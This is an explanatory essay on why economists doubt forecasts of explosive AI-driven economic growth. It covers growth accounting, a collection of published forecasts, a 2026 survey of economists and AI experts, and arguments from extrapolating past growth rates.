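# Why economists doubt forecasts of explosive AI growth: their rules of thumb and when those rules fail

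## What explosive growth means and how far apart the forecasts are

Explosive growth means that the economy grows by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate, for years. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Many people who build artificial intelligence expect it to raise growth to 10 or even 30 percent a year, some of them within a decade. Most economists expect growth to stay within a percentage point or two of its recent rate. After fifteen years of growth at 30 percent, the economy would be more than thirty times as large as it would be at 3 percent.

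The forecasts disagree about the growth of gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. Goods that firms use up in production aren't counted separately, so the flour in a loaf counts once, in the price of the bread. GDP values goods at what buyers pay, so a free chatbot adds little to it directly. Economists adjust GDP for inflation before comparing years, and divide it by population to get GDP per person, a closer guide to living standards. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole planet. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, treats it as the number of people times their average income, so it can double because there are twice as many people or because people are twice as rich on average.

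Writers define "explosive" growth differently. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent a year in gross world product, so that the world economy doubles every two to three years instead of every twenty to thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) also uses 30 percent, but measures growth from the highest level world product has ever reached, so a quick recovery from a crash doesn't count. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu used at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. A wager on US GDP per person, described in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), uses a lower threshold of 15 percent in a single year, also measured from the previous peak. One exceptional year could settle that wager even if the economy came nowhere near growing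 20 percent a year for a decade.

Growth compounds, so gaps that look small in one year become very large in fifteen:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.7 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

An extra 1.5 percentage points of annual growth is near the top of what most economists expect from AI. Added to a 2 percent trend, it would make the economy about a quarter larger after fifteen years than the trend alone would, so an economist who forecasts it still expects AI to have a large effect. Explosive growth would be a much more drastic change. Davidson illustrates it with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

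These are rates sustained over many years, and a single quarter is a poor guide to them. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second. GDP actually grew a little over 1 percent in the third quarter, and the annual rate is what that growth would compound to over a year. Annual rates calculated this way swing widely from quarter to quarter.

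### Where growth comes from

Economists usually begin with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. The most common one is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. The exponent a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If a is 0.375, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 30 percent, and raising it another 30 percent requires doubling capital again.

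The same formula, rewritten in growth rates, becomes growth accounting:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of L

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) covers American private business outside farming. In 2025 output grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 percent and labour (hours worked, adjusted for the make-up of the workforce) by 1.1 percent. With a at 0.375, capital contributed about 1.0 point of output growth and labour about 0.7. Subtracting both from 2.6 leaves 0.9 for TFP; the published figure, 0.8, differs because of rounding. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of new technology, but also of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from one use to another.

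Growth accounting also shows roughly what growth of 30 percent a year would require. If TFP and labour each kept growing at 1 percent, capital would have to nearly double every year. If capital and labour kept growing at their 2025 pace, TFP would have to grow by about 28 percent a year, some thirty times its average since 1987. Economists who look at those two numbers tend not to consider faster growth in labour, which is where the case for explosive growth starts. Erdil and Besiroglu build their argument on the premise that if AI systems can do the work that people do, firms can add to the effective workforce by buying computers.

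Labour productivity, a third measure that often causes confusion, is output per hour worked. It rises when TFP rises, but also when each worker has more capital to work with. American labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), well above any recent figure for TFP alone. A gain in TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital until it regains its old ratio to output. By then, labour productivity has risen by the TFP gain divided by (1−a), which is 1.5 to 1.6 times the TFP gain if a is between a third and 0.375. GDP equals labour productivity times hours worked, so if AI put many people out of work, output per hour could rise sharply while GDP rose much less.

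### The forecasts for the next decade

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts covering roughly 2025 to 2035. One version, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), lists fourteen studies. Several come from banks and official bodies: Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Another is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The academic studies include those by Daron Acemoglu; Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek; and Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The highest forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

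| Forecast | Figure per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | +0.07 points | TFP, United States |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | +0.15 points | Productivity and GDP, United States |
| IMF (2025) | +0.2 points | Productivity, Europe |
| OECD (2024) | +0.25 to 0.6 points | TFP, United States |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | +1.5 points | Labour productivity, United States |
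| BIS (2024) | +2.5 points | GDP |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | +2.8 points | Productivity and output, United States |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18% in total | Output, if AI automates all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30% in total | Gross world product by 2035, model's default settings |

Ten of the fourteen studies put AI's contribution between 0.07 and 1.5 points a year. A small part of the spread comes from the choice of measure. The OECD's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP becomes 0.4 to 0.9 points when restated as labour productivity, an increase by the multiple that the production function implies. In the BIS study, AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth, an assumption in line with Goldman Sachs, and GDP is almost 30 percent higher after ten years because extra investment follows. Putting the Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs estimates on the same measure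 narrows the gap between them from a factor of about twenty to about fourteen.

Cunningham's later chart, reported in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), sorts forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Most of the insiders' forecasts are for growth of between 3 and 30 percent a year. Moll and Imas quote several recent insider forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speaks of 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as 100 percent a year, which is probably uncharitable, because the quote doesn't specify how long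 each doubling would take, and two doublings in a decade need only 15 percent a year.

Forecasts also vary within each camp. Korinek is an academic economist, but growth rises roughly tenfold in his scenario with Suh. Moll and Imas, economists who argue against double-digit growth, consider 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, which is higher than almost all the other economists' forecasts in the collection. On the other side, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast 3 to 5 percent in 2025, though by October 2026 he was arguing that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Elon Musk, who endorsed Douglas's remark about doublings, guessed in September 2026 that AI would raise American growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent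 in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Even Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, does not personally predict that US growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Public statements also come from people who choose to make them. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI-company employees' median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5 percent, the same as the economists' median.

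Several of the high numbers are conditional forecasts of what happens if a stated event occurs, such as the automation of all work. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is one, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the condition is. People can still disagree widely after agreeing on a condition. Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed AI able to do most or all human tasks, but Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

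### A one-time gain or a faster rate

Two forecasts can agree about the next ten years but differ afterwards. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, whose work Cunningham summarises, explain the difference with simple numbers. If AI makes knowledge workers 30 percent more productive, and their work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. Spread over ten years, this adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the economy stays 18 percent richer than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect.

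The three add that more productive researchers and engineers may also speed up innovation. They put this growth effect at one extra percentage point a year, indefinitely. With their baseline growth of 1.5 percent a year, output is about 60 percent higher after twenty years with the level effect alone, and nearly doubles when the growth effect is added. Penn Wharton's forecast is close to a pure level effect, because AI's boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, for a total gain of 3.7 percent by 2075.

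A level effect can still count as explosive growth if it is large and fast enough, because the definitions above require years of very fast growth but don't require it to last forever. For example, if output rises tenfold in a decade, it grows by an average of about 26 percent a year, whatever happens afterwards.

### What the forecasters assume

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, traces the spread to three assumptions. The quadrillion dollars in the title is the gap between the forecasts by 2035. Much of that gap comes from applying Epoch's growth rate for the world to the American economy, but Shenk's explanation of the spread does not depend on the size of the gap.

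Acemoglu and Korinek make different assumptions about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, and expects AI to make little progress on the hard ones for now. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as developers add computing power. Shenk proposes using wages to test the two views. If copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses and electricians holds steady, Acemoglu's division fits better. If pay gaps between occupations close faster than retraining can explain, Korinek's scale does.

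Forecasters also disagree about how much institutions will slow the adoption of AI. A hospital that wants software to read its scans has to deal with device regulators, malpractice law and insurers' payment codes, however accurate the software is. The OECD's economists give such obstacles a large role. Goldman Sachs expects the prospect of profit to attract enough investment to overcome them, as happened with electricity, although by Shenk's count that took forty years. Faster adoption in regulated sectors such as health care would be a sign that the obstacles are being overcome.

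The last assumption is about whether AI can automate innovation. If discovery still depends on the number of human researchers, AI gives output a one-time boost and perhaps a modestly higher growth rate. If research output begins to rise with computing power instead, growth can feed on itself. Automated innovation matters a great deal, but explosive growth does not strictly require it. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output in a model with no technological progress can grow more than 30 percent a year if AI workers are cheap enough to build.

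In May 2026 Shenk judged that the sceptics were ahead so far, citing AI use below 10 percent in most sectors and no upturn in scientific productivity. AI's abilities have advanced quickly since then, but that does not by itself settle the argument about GDP. By September Moll and Imas were calling themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and saying the explosion in capabilities was already under way, yet they still thought growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within fifteen years.

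### Forecasting by rule of thumb

Clancy doubts that economists' models can work so far beyond the experience they were designed to explain. Economists therefore rely much of the time on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a forecast without a full model of what is being forecast. One such rule is that growth will be about what it has been, which assumes that whatever kept growth steady in the past is still operating. The rule has a good record, since American GDP per person kept growing at around 2 percent a year through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and the arrival of computers. But in all that time people still had to do much of the work and nearly all of the research, so we can't tell from the record what happens once they don't.

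We can test any such rule, and the forecasts of explosive growth, by asking what it assumes, how well it has done, and when its assumptions fail. The computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months over the past decade, and many insiders expect it to keep growing and economic output to rise with it. That assumes investors will keep paying for chips and that more computing power will keep producing work customers want to buy. The growth in computing power has been impressive so far, but the record of its effect on output is still very short.

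## What economists forecast and the reasons they give

From October 2025 to February 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and thirteen co-authors asked economists to forecast growth and explain their reasons in writing. The team published the results in March 2026 as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists made one forecast based on their own view of where AI is heading and another that assumed AI would advance very fast. The second is more revealing because an economist who expects ordinary growth might simply doubt that AI will become very capable. Even assuming very fast progress, the median forecast was only 3.5 percent growth a year for the late 2040s.

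### Who answered the survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts. About 3 percent finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. After removing people who didn't fit the intended groups, the team had 69 economists and 52 "AI experts". Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy at think tanks and similar organizations. The team also surveyed 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people who had ranked among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting competitions.

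Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change and 24 study the economics of AI. The team also invited every Nobel laureate in economics and a list of other famous names, but only two of them took part. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than the full group invited. Only 26 percent had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57 percent of everyone invited.

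To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to economists whose experience level or continent was underrepresented. The weighting left the economists' overall forecast at 2.5 percent but lowered their forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, so senior and North American economists were probably more cautious. That half-point change is small compared with the gap between these forecasts and growth of 20 or 30 percent. Weighting can't correct for differences that don't appear in public career records, and economists who give up a working day to answer questions about AI may differ from their colleagues in such ways.

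### Three scenarios and the forecasts for each

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day. With moderate progress, it completes nearly all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go wherever human drivers can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home and do the full range of factory jobs.

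A capability counts only if AI performs the task about as reliably as a professional and costs no more than the professional is paid. The scenarios don't specify how quickly firms would adopt these systems, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Their combined 61.4 percent for moderate or rapid progress was almost the same as the AI experts' figure. The growth forecasts below are medians, and each covers average annual growth over five years.

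| Group | Chance of rapid progress | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The surveyed economists expect roughly a percentage point more growth in the 2040s than official projections do, and AI is presumably a large part of the reason. Their overall forecast of 2.5 percent is close to the American economy's growth of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, but official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages. Of nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29, eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two available for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

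Growth of 3.5 percent would also be a considerable change. It would make the American economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than the overall forecast implies. It would approach the 4.1 percent average of the post-war boom from 1951 to 1973, but it would be far from explosive. In the rapid-progress scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s, while three quarters of the economists forecast 4.5 percent or less.

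Individual economists were much less certain than one would guess from the medians. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 percent. A few described much more extreme outcomes in their written answers. One gave 20 percent growth as a best case and at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would reduce output to nothing, adding that such numbers "become somewhat meaningless at this point".

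### The reasons economists wrote down

Karger and colleagues used language models to identify and tag the themes in these answers, and people checked the results. The researchers list the most common themes but publish no counts. When explaining their growth forecasts, economists most often discussed AI's effect on productivity, past growth rates, delays in adoption, political and economic obstacles, extreme outcomes under rapid progress, and an ageing workforce. The reason they gave most often for why very capable AI would add so little growth was slow and uneven adoption.

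The answers are more varied than this list. One economist pointed out that the median manufacturing firm took fifty years to switch to electricity. Another expected AI to spread faster because most firms can rent computing power from cloud providers, and so expected most of the gains to be over by the late 2040s. A third, who forecast only 1.5 percent growth for 2025–29, argued that GDP misses many uses of AI and that cheaper medical diagnoses could even lower the measured output of medicine. This economist also expected rising inequality to hold back demand.

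According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some mentioned the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Others thought that many people stopping work would reduce GDP. Respondents in the top fifth of growth forecasts relied mostly on scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh every obstacle to growth. Many of the more cautious economists also thought AI could raise growth most through research, so the two groups disagree about how much, and how soon, faster scientific progress would raise output.

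### Whether the reasons lead to 3.5 percent

The economists' reasons explain their forecasts for 2025–29 well. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, after that period ends, and firms would have had little time to reorganise around abilities that had only just appeared. Their forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to explain. By then AI would have outperformed people at most tasks for at least fifteen years, which is more than enough time to build power plants and robot factories.

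The economists' other forecasts make slow adoption a less convincing explanation for that period. They expected workers to use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in 62 percent of working hours by 2050 under rapid progress, up from about 3 percent in 2024. Workers can use a tool for part of a job without their firm reorganising around it, so some delay could remain. But if AI followed the path of electricity, the productivity gains might well arrive in the late 2040s.

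Problems such as ageing, trade wars and climate change could keep growth low, but most of them would do so whether AI advanced slowly or quickly. The economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 2.0 percent under slow AI progress and 3.5 percent under rapid progress. A shrinking workforce can help explain why the slow-progress forecast is 2.0 percent instead of 3.0, but not why AI that surpasses people at most tasks adds only 1.5 points.

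The possibility of disaster doesn't explain much either, because the forecasts are medians. If an economist gives a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe that ends growth, the average outcome falls sharply, but the median only moves from the 50th percentile of the non-catastrophic outcomes to about the 44th. For the median to fall a long way, the economist would have to put the chance of catastrophe at nearly 50 percent.

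A better explanation is that the boom falls between the two periods the survey asked about, 2025–29 and 2045–49, perhaps in the 2030s, though the median economist doesn't seem to have had this in mind. One economist did make the argument explicitly, saying that growth is fastest while firms are adopting a technology and slows once they have all adopted it. This is the level effect again, and it is a serious argument. But economists forecast that the median American household's income in 2050, adjusted for inflation, would be $100,000 under rapid progress and about $92,000 under slow progress. If a boom had multiplied the size of the economy, the gap would be only 9 percent if almost none of the gains reached the typical household.

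Some respondents may also have imagined something weaker than the scenario described. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. With highly capable software but limited robots, many people would still have to cook, build and care for the sick, so growth of 3.5 percent is easier to believe.

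The economists' employment forecasts suggest that their low growth forecasts depend on people remaining necessary for much of what the economy produces. Under rapid progress, where machines can do most tasks at least as cheaply and reliably as people, they expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now, with unemployment at 6 percent. Employers would still be paying about half of all adults to work. The economists who expected AI to raise growth most also expected it to replace more workers. About a quarter forecast growth of at least 5 percent for 2025–29 under rapid progress, and they expected 47 percent of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, compared with 58 percent in the forecasts of the rest. These groups are small, at 15 and 44 people.

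### Whether the dispute is about AI or about the economy

Cunningham thinks economists and AI insiders mostly agree about economics but disagree about how fast AI will improve. If he is right, people who agree about future AI capabilities should largely agree about growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the spread in growth forecasts comes from disagreement about AI capabilities and how much comes from disagreement about their economic effects.

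They measured spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which can be split into parts that add up to the whole. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, then imagined drawing a growth rate in three steps: pick a scenario, pick an economist, and pick a growth rate from the range that economist considers possible in that scenario. Each step adds to the variance, which splits into four parts.

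| Source of spread in economists' forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

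Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Where economists do disagree, it is almost entirely about how fast the economy will grow at a given level of AI capability, rather than which level AI will reach. AI experts and superforecasters show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham is wrong to attribute the disagreement mainly to differing expectations about AI capability.

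The 0.3 percent is less damaging to Cunningham than it looks, however. Write p for the chance that an economist gives to rapid progress, and d for the extra growth that economists on average expect rapid progress to bring. Disagreement about capabilities then contributes

variance of p × d²

to the total. Working backwards from the published shares for 2025–29, d is about 1 percentage point, and p has a standard deviation, a measure of how far economists typically are from their average, of about 0.08. The contribution is therefore 0.08² × 1², or 0.0064, out of a total variance of 2.2. If economists expected rapid progress to add 20 points to growth, the very same differences in p would contribute 0.08² × 20², or about 2.6, which is more than the whole of the present total. Disagreement about capabilities matters so little in this sample because the economists expect capabilities to make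 so little difference to growth.

The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI capabilities in 2045, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about the economy. One respondent wrote that AI's state in 2030 has very little bearing on its state in 2050. Another expected every scenario to reach the rapid level by 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have understood the same scenario differently, but they think the effect was small.

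Economists' growth forecasts rose by only one percentage point when they assumed that AI surpasses people at most tasks. This is simpler and better evidence against Cunningham than the variance calculation, because the forecasts should have risen dramatically if economists doubted explosive growth mainly because they doubted AI. Economists who considered rapid AI progress more likely also did not expect much more growth from it. For 2025–29, the half who considered it more likely forecast 3.3 percent growth if it happened, and the other half forecast 3.5 percent. For the late 2040s, the forecasts were 4.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

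Cunningham's explanation may still be right about the most vocal people in the public debate. The survey included few people who expect growth of 30 percent, and some of them may expect faster AI progress than its rapid scenario describes. Someone who expects millions of AI systems to be doing research and improving one another by 2030 disagrees with most economists about both AI and the economy.

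### How critics explain the economists

The Conf's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes a talk that Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, gave at Stanford in October 2025. He began with a survey of leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon. Nearly all of them expected the world economy to grow by around 2 percent a year over the coming century, and most were 90 percent confident that the rate would be between 1 and 4 percent. At the other extreme, he cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sees a 40 percent chance that by 2040 there will be a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of an entire star.

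Besiroglu traced the economists' scepticism to three habits. They anchor on the steady growth of the decades since the Second World War. They share their discipline's preference for simple models that stay close to observable data, so they distrust claims about abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. They also tend to study what happens when existing tools become cheaper and more common, which leaves out tools that can do entirely new things. He added that some arguments for rapid change are as concrete as the economists' own, such as a calculation about the cost of computer chips that match the brain.

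Economists' written answers in the survey support the charge that they anchored on past growth. It was among their most common themes. The survey may have encouraged this, because respondents entered their forecasts beside a chart of historical data, which Karger and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the low numbers. But superforecasters, who earned that title by being right more often than other people, relied on past growth more than any other group. Anchoring on the past is common among good forecasters and helps them in most forecasting contests. Those contests mostly concern events a few months or years away, so we can't tell from them whether anchoring still helps when a forecast spans 25 years and a change in what machines can do.

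The alleged conservatism of economics as a discipline explains less. If it were the main cause, people outside the discipline should give very different forecasts, but under rapid progress superforecasters expect growth of 4.0 percent in the late 2040s, the public 4.5 percent and AI experts 5.3 percent. Training in economics might account for a point or two, but it can't explain why even the AI experts' forecast is so far below 30 percent.

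Besiroglu's remaining point is about new abilities. The rapid scenario listed these in detail, so economists couldn't overlook them, and some wrote that AI able to do research would be "a game changer". Yet they estimated how long the effects would take by looking at electrification, cars and personal computers, which made human workers more productive but took time to have their full effect because workers had to learn new methods. AI that surpasses people at most tasks might not be delayed in the same way. This is close to what Besiroglu means, although the fault is more in the choice of precedent than in a failure to notice what AI might do.

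His account also differs from the economists' answers in that he describes how they come to hold their views, while they argue that the views are correct. Firms could be slow to adopt AI even if every economist who says so relies too much on recent history.

### Why argument has not brought the sides together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for a tournament on the future of technology, where people who disagreed spent a great deal of time trying to persuade one another. Asterisk describes the tournament in its August 2026 essay. One task was to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100, a lower bar than explosive growth.

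The median superforecaster initially gave explosive growth a 5 percent probability, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the experts' was still 25 percent, so the experts' median had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

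The tournament covered dozens of topics, so participants may have had too little time for each. The institute therefore ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement.

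The essay's author is evidently Clancy, since he is a sceptic who recalls taking part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. The same economic model, for example, can produce runaway growth or business as usual depending on its assumptions, so a reader who doubts the assumptions learns little from the result. People therefore stay close to their starting beliefs, which they formed over a lifetime from evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

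The rule for updating probabilities shows how strong an argument would have to be. It works with odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. Moving a superforecaster from 2.5 percent (odds of 1 to 39) to the AI experts' 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3) would take evidence with a strength of 13. An argument with a strength of 2 would raise the superforecaster's probability only to about 5 percent.

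Clancy admits that this explanation is close to a tautology, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition. It does fit what Karger and colleagues found in the written answers, where economists gave the most weight to factors that came from general views of how economies and institutions work and had little to do with the scenario they were given. It also suggests that Cunningham and Karger disagree partly about how to classify the same belief. The view that economies absorb new technology gradually is both a starting belief and what determines someone's expectations for any given level of AI.

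However, starting beliefs vary within each profession. In the survey, people disagreed more within each group than between groups. The explanation also doesn't show which starting belief is better, and the tournament's question might not be settled until 2100.

### Signs of movement among economists

The famous economists who were mostly missing from Karger's survey had answered a much shorter question in an earlier poll by the Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls economists at leading American universities. The center asked whether AI will lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Most of the panel were uncertain about the size of the effect, though they agreed that it would be positive. Acemoglu wrote that the applications needed for substantial growth "aren't around yet". Chad Syverson of the University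 of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought the statistics would probably understate them at first. The poll didn't define "substantial", so economists who expected anything from half a percentage point of extra growth to twenty points could agree with the statement.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly, ran a shorter version of Karger's survey in February and early March 2026, which gives some idea of how views were changing. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Growth forecasts for the late 2040s were only half a point higher, at 3.0 percent overall and 4.0 percent under rapid progress, and those for 2025–29 under rapid progress were slightly lower. The two surveys drew on different people, so timing may explain only part of the difference. Still, the panel's economists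 thought rapid progress much more likely but forecast little extra growth, as we would expect of people who think that AI capabilities have a modest effect on growth.

In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and more than 180 other economists and AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The statement, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), also calls for research and new institutions to prepare. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Cunningham organised it with Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Few leading economists would have signed such a warning if they were sure that AI would be an ordinary technology.

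However, the announcement contains no growth forecast and no estimate of how likely the transformation is. Michael Spence, one of the laureates, stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are, and Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. A transformation could also mainly change who has work and who owns the machines, with growth at 4 or 5 percent. Acemoglu and Korinek both signed, although their growth estimates are near opposite ends of Cunningham's collection. Acemoglu signed because he believes AI needs to be redirected to benefit workers and society, which an economist can support while expecting very little extra growth.

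## Extrapolating from past growth rates

Past growth was among the reasons economists gave most often in Karger's survey, and superforecasters relied on it even more. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Income per person in the leading economy has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years.
2. Electricity, cars and computers arrived during that time, and none of them raised the rate for long.
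3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. Income per person will therefore go on growing by about 2 percent a year.

Total GDP grows faster than GDP per person by the growth rate of the population. Economists can use the rule without knowing why growth was 2 percent instead of 10, which is useful because they have only partly explained that.

### How steady growth has been

In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) reports that American GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars. It stayed close to a trend line of 2 percent annual growth for nearly the whole period. The one obvious exception was the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by almost 20 percent in four years. By 1939 it was passing its earlier peak.

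The rule looks accurate even when the forecaster can see only the early part of the record. In 1995 Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a trend line through American incomes since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5 percent, though the economist would have needed figures that nobody had compiled yet. The error is that small partly because of the dates chosen. Growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, so extending the earlier average to 2007 gives an income 30 percent too low. Even that gap comes from underestimating growth by less than half a percentage point a year for 78 years. An economy growing 30 percent a year would close it in under a year and a half.

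Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes a chart in which Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas apply the rule to AI. They extend the average growth rate from 1870 to 2024, 1.9 percent a year, to 2050. In their "reasonable" AI scenario, growth is about 0.3 points higher for a decade, which makes the average American roughly $2,900 a year richer by 2050. The 0.3 is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that goes up to 3.0. The chart also has a line that shoots upward and one that falls to zero, representing human extinction. Wynne and Derr rightly see little empirical evidence for either, but growth data since 1870 could hardly contain any.

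A jump to explosive growth would be a drastic break with this history. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, quotes Clancy's calculation that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about ninety years of 2 percent growth, which was enough "to go from covered wagons to rocket ships".

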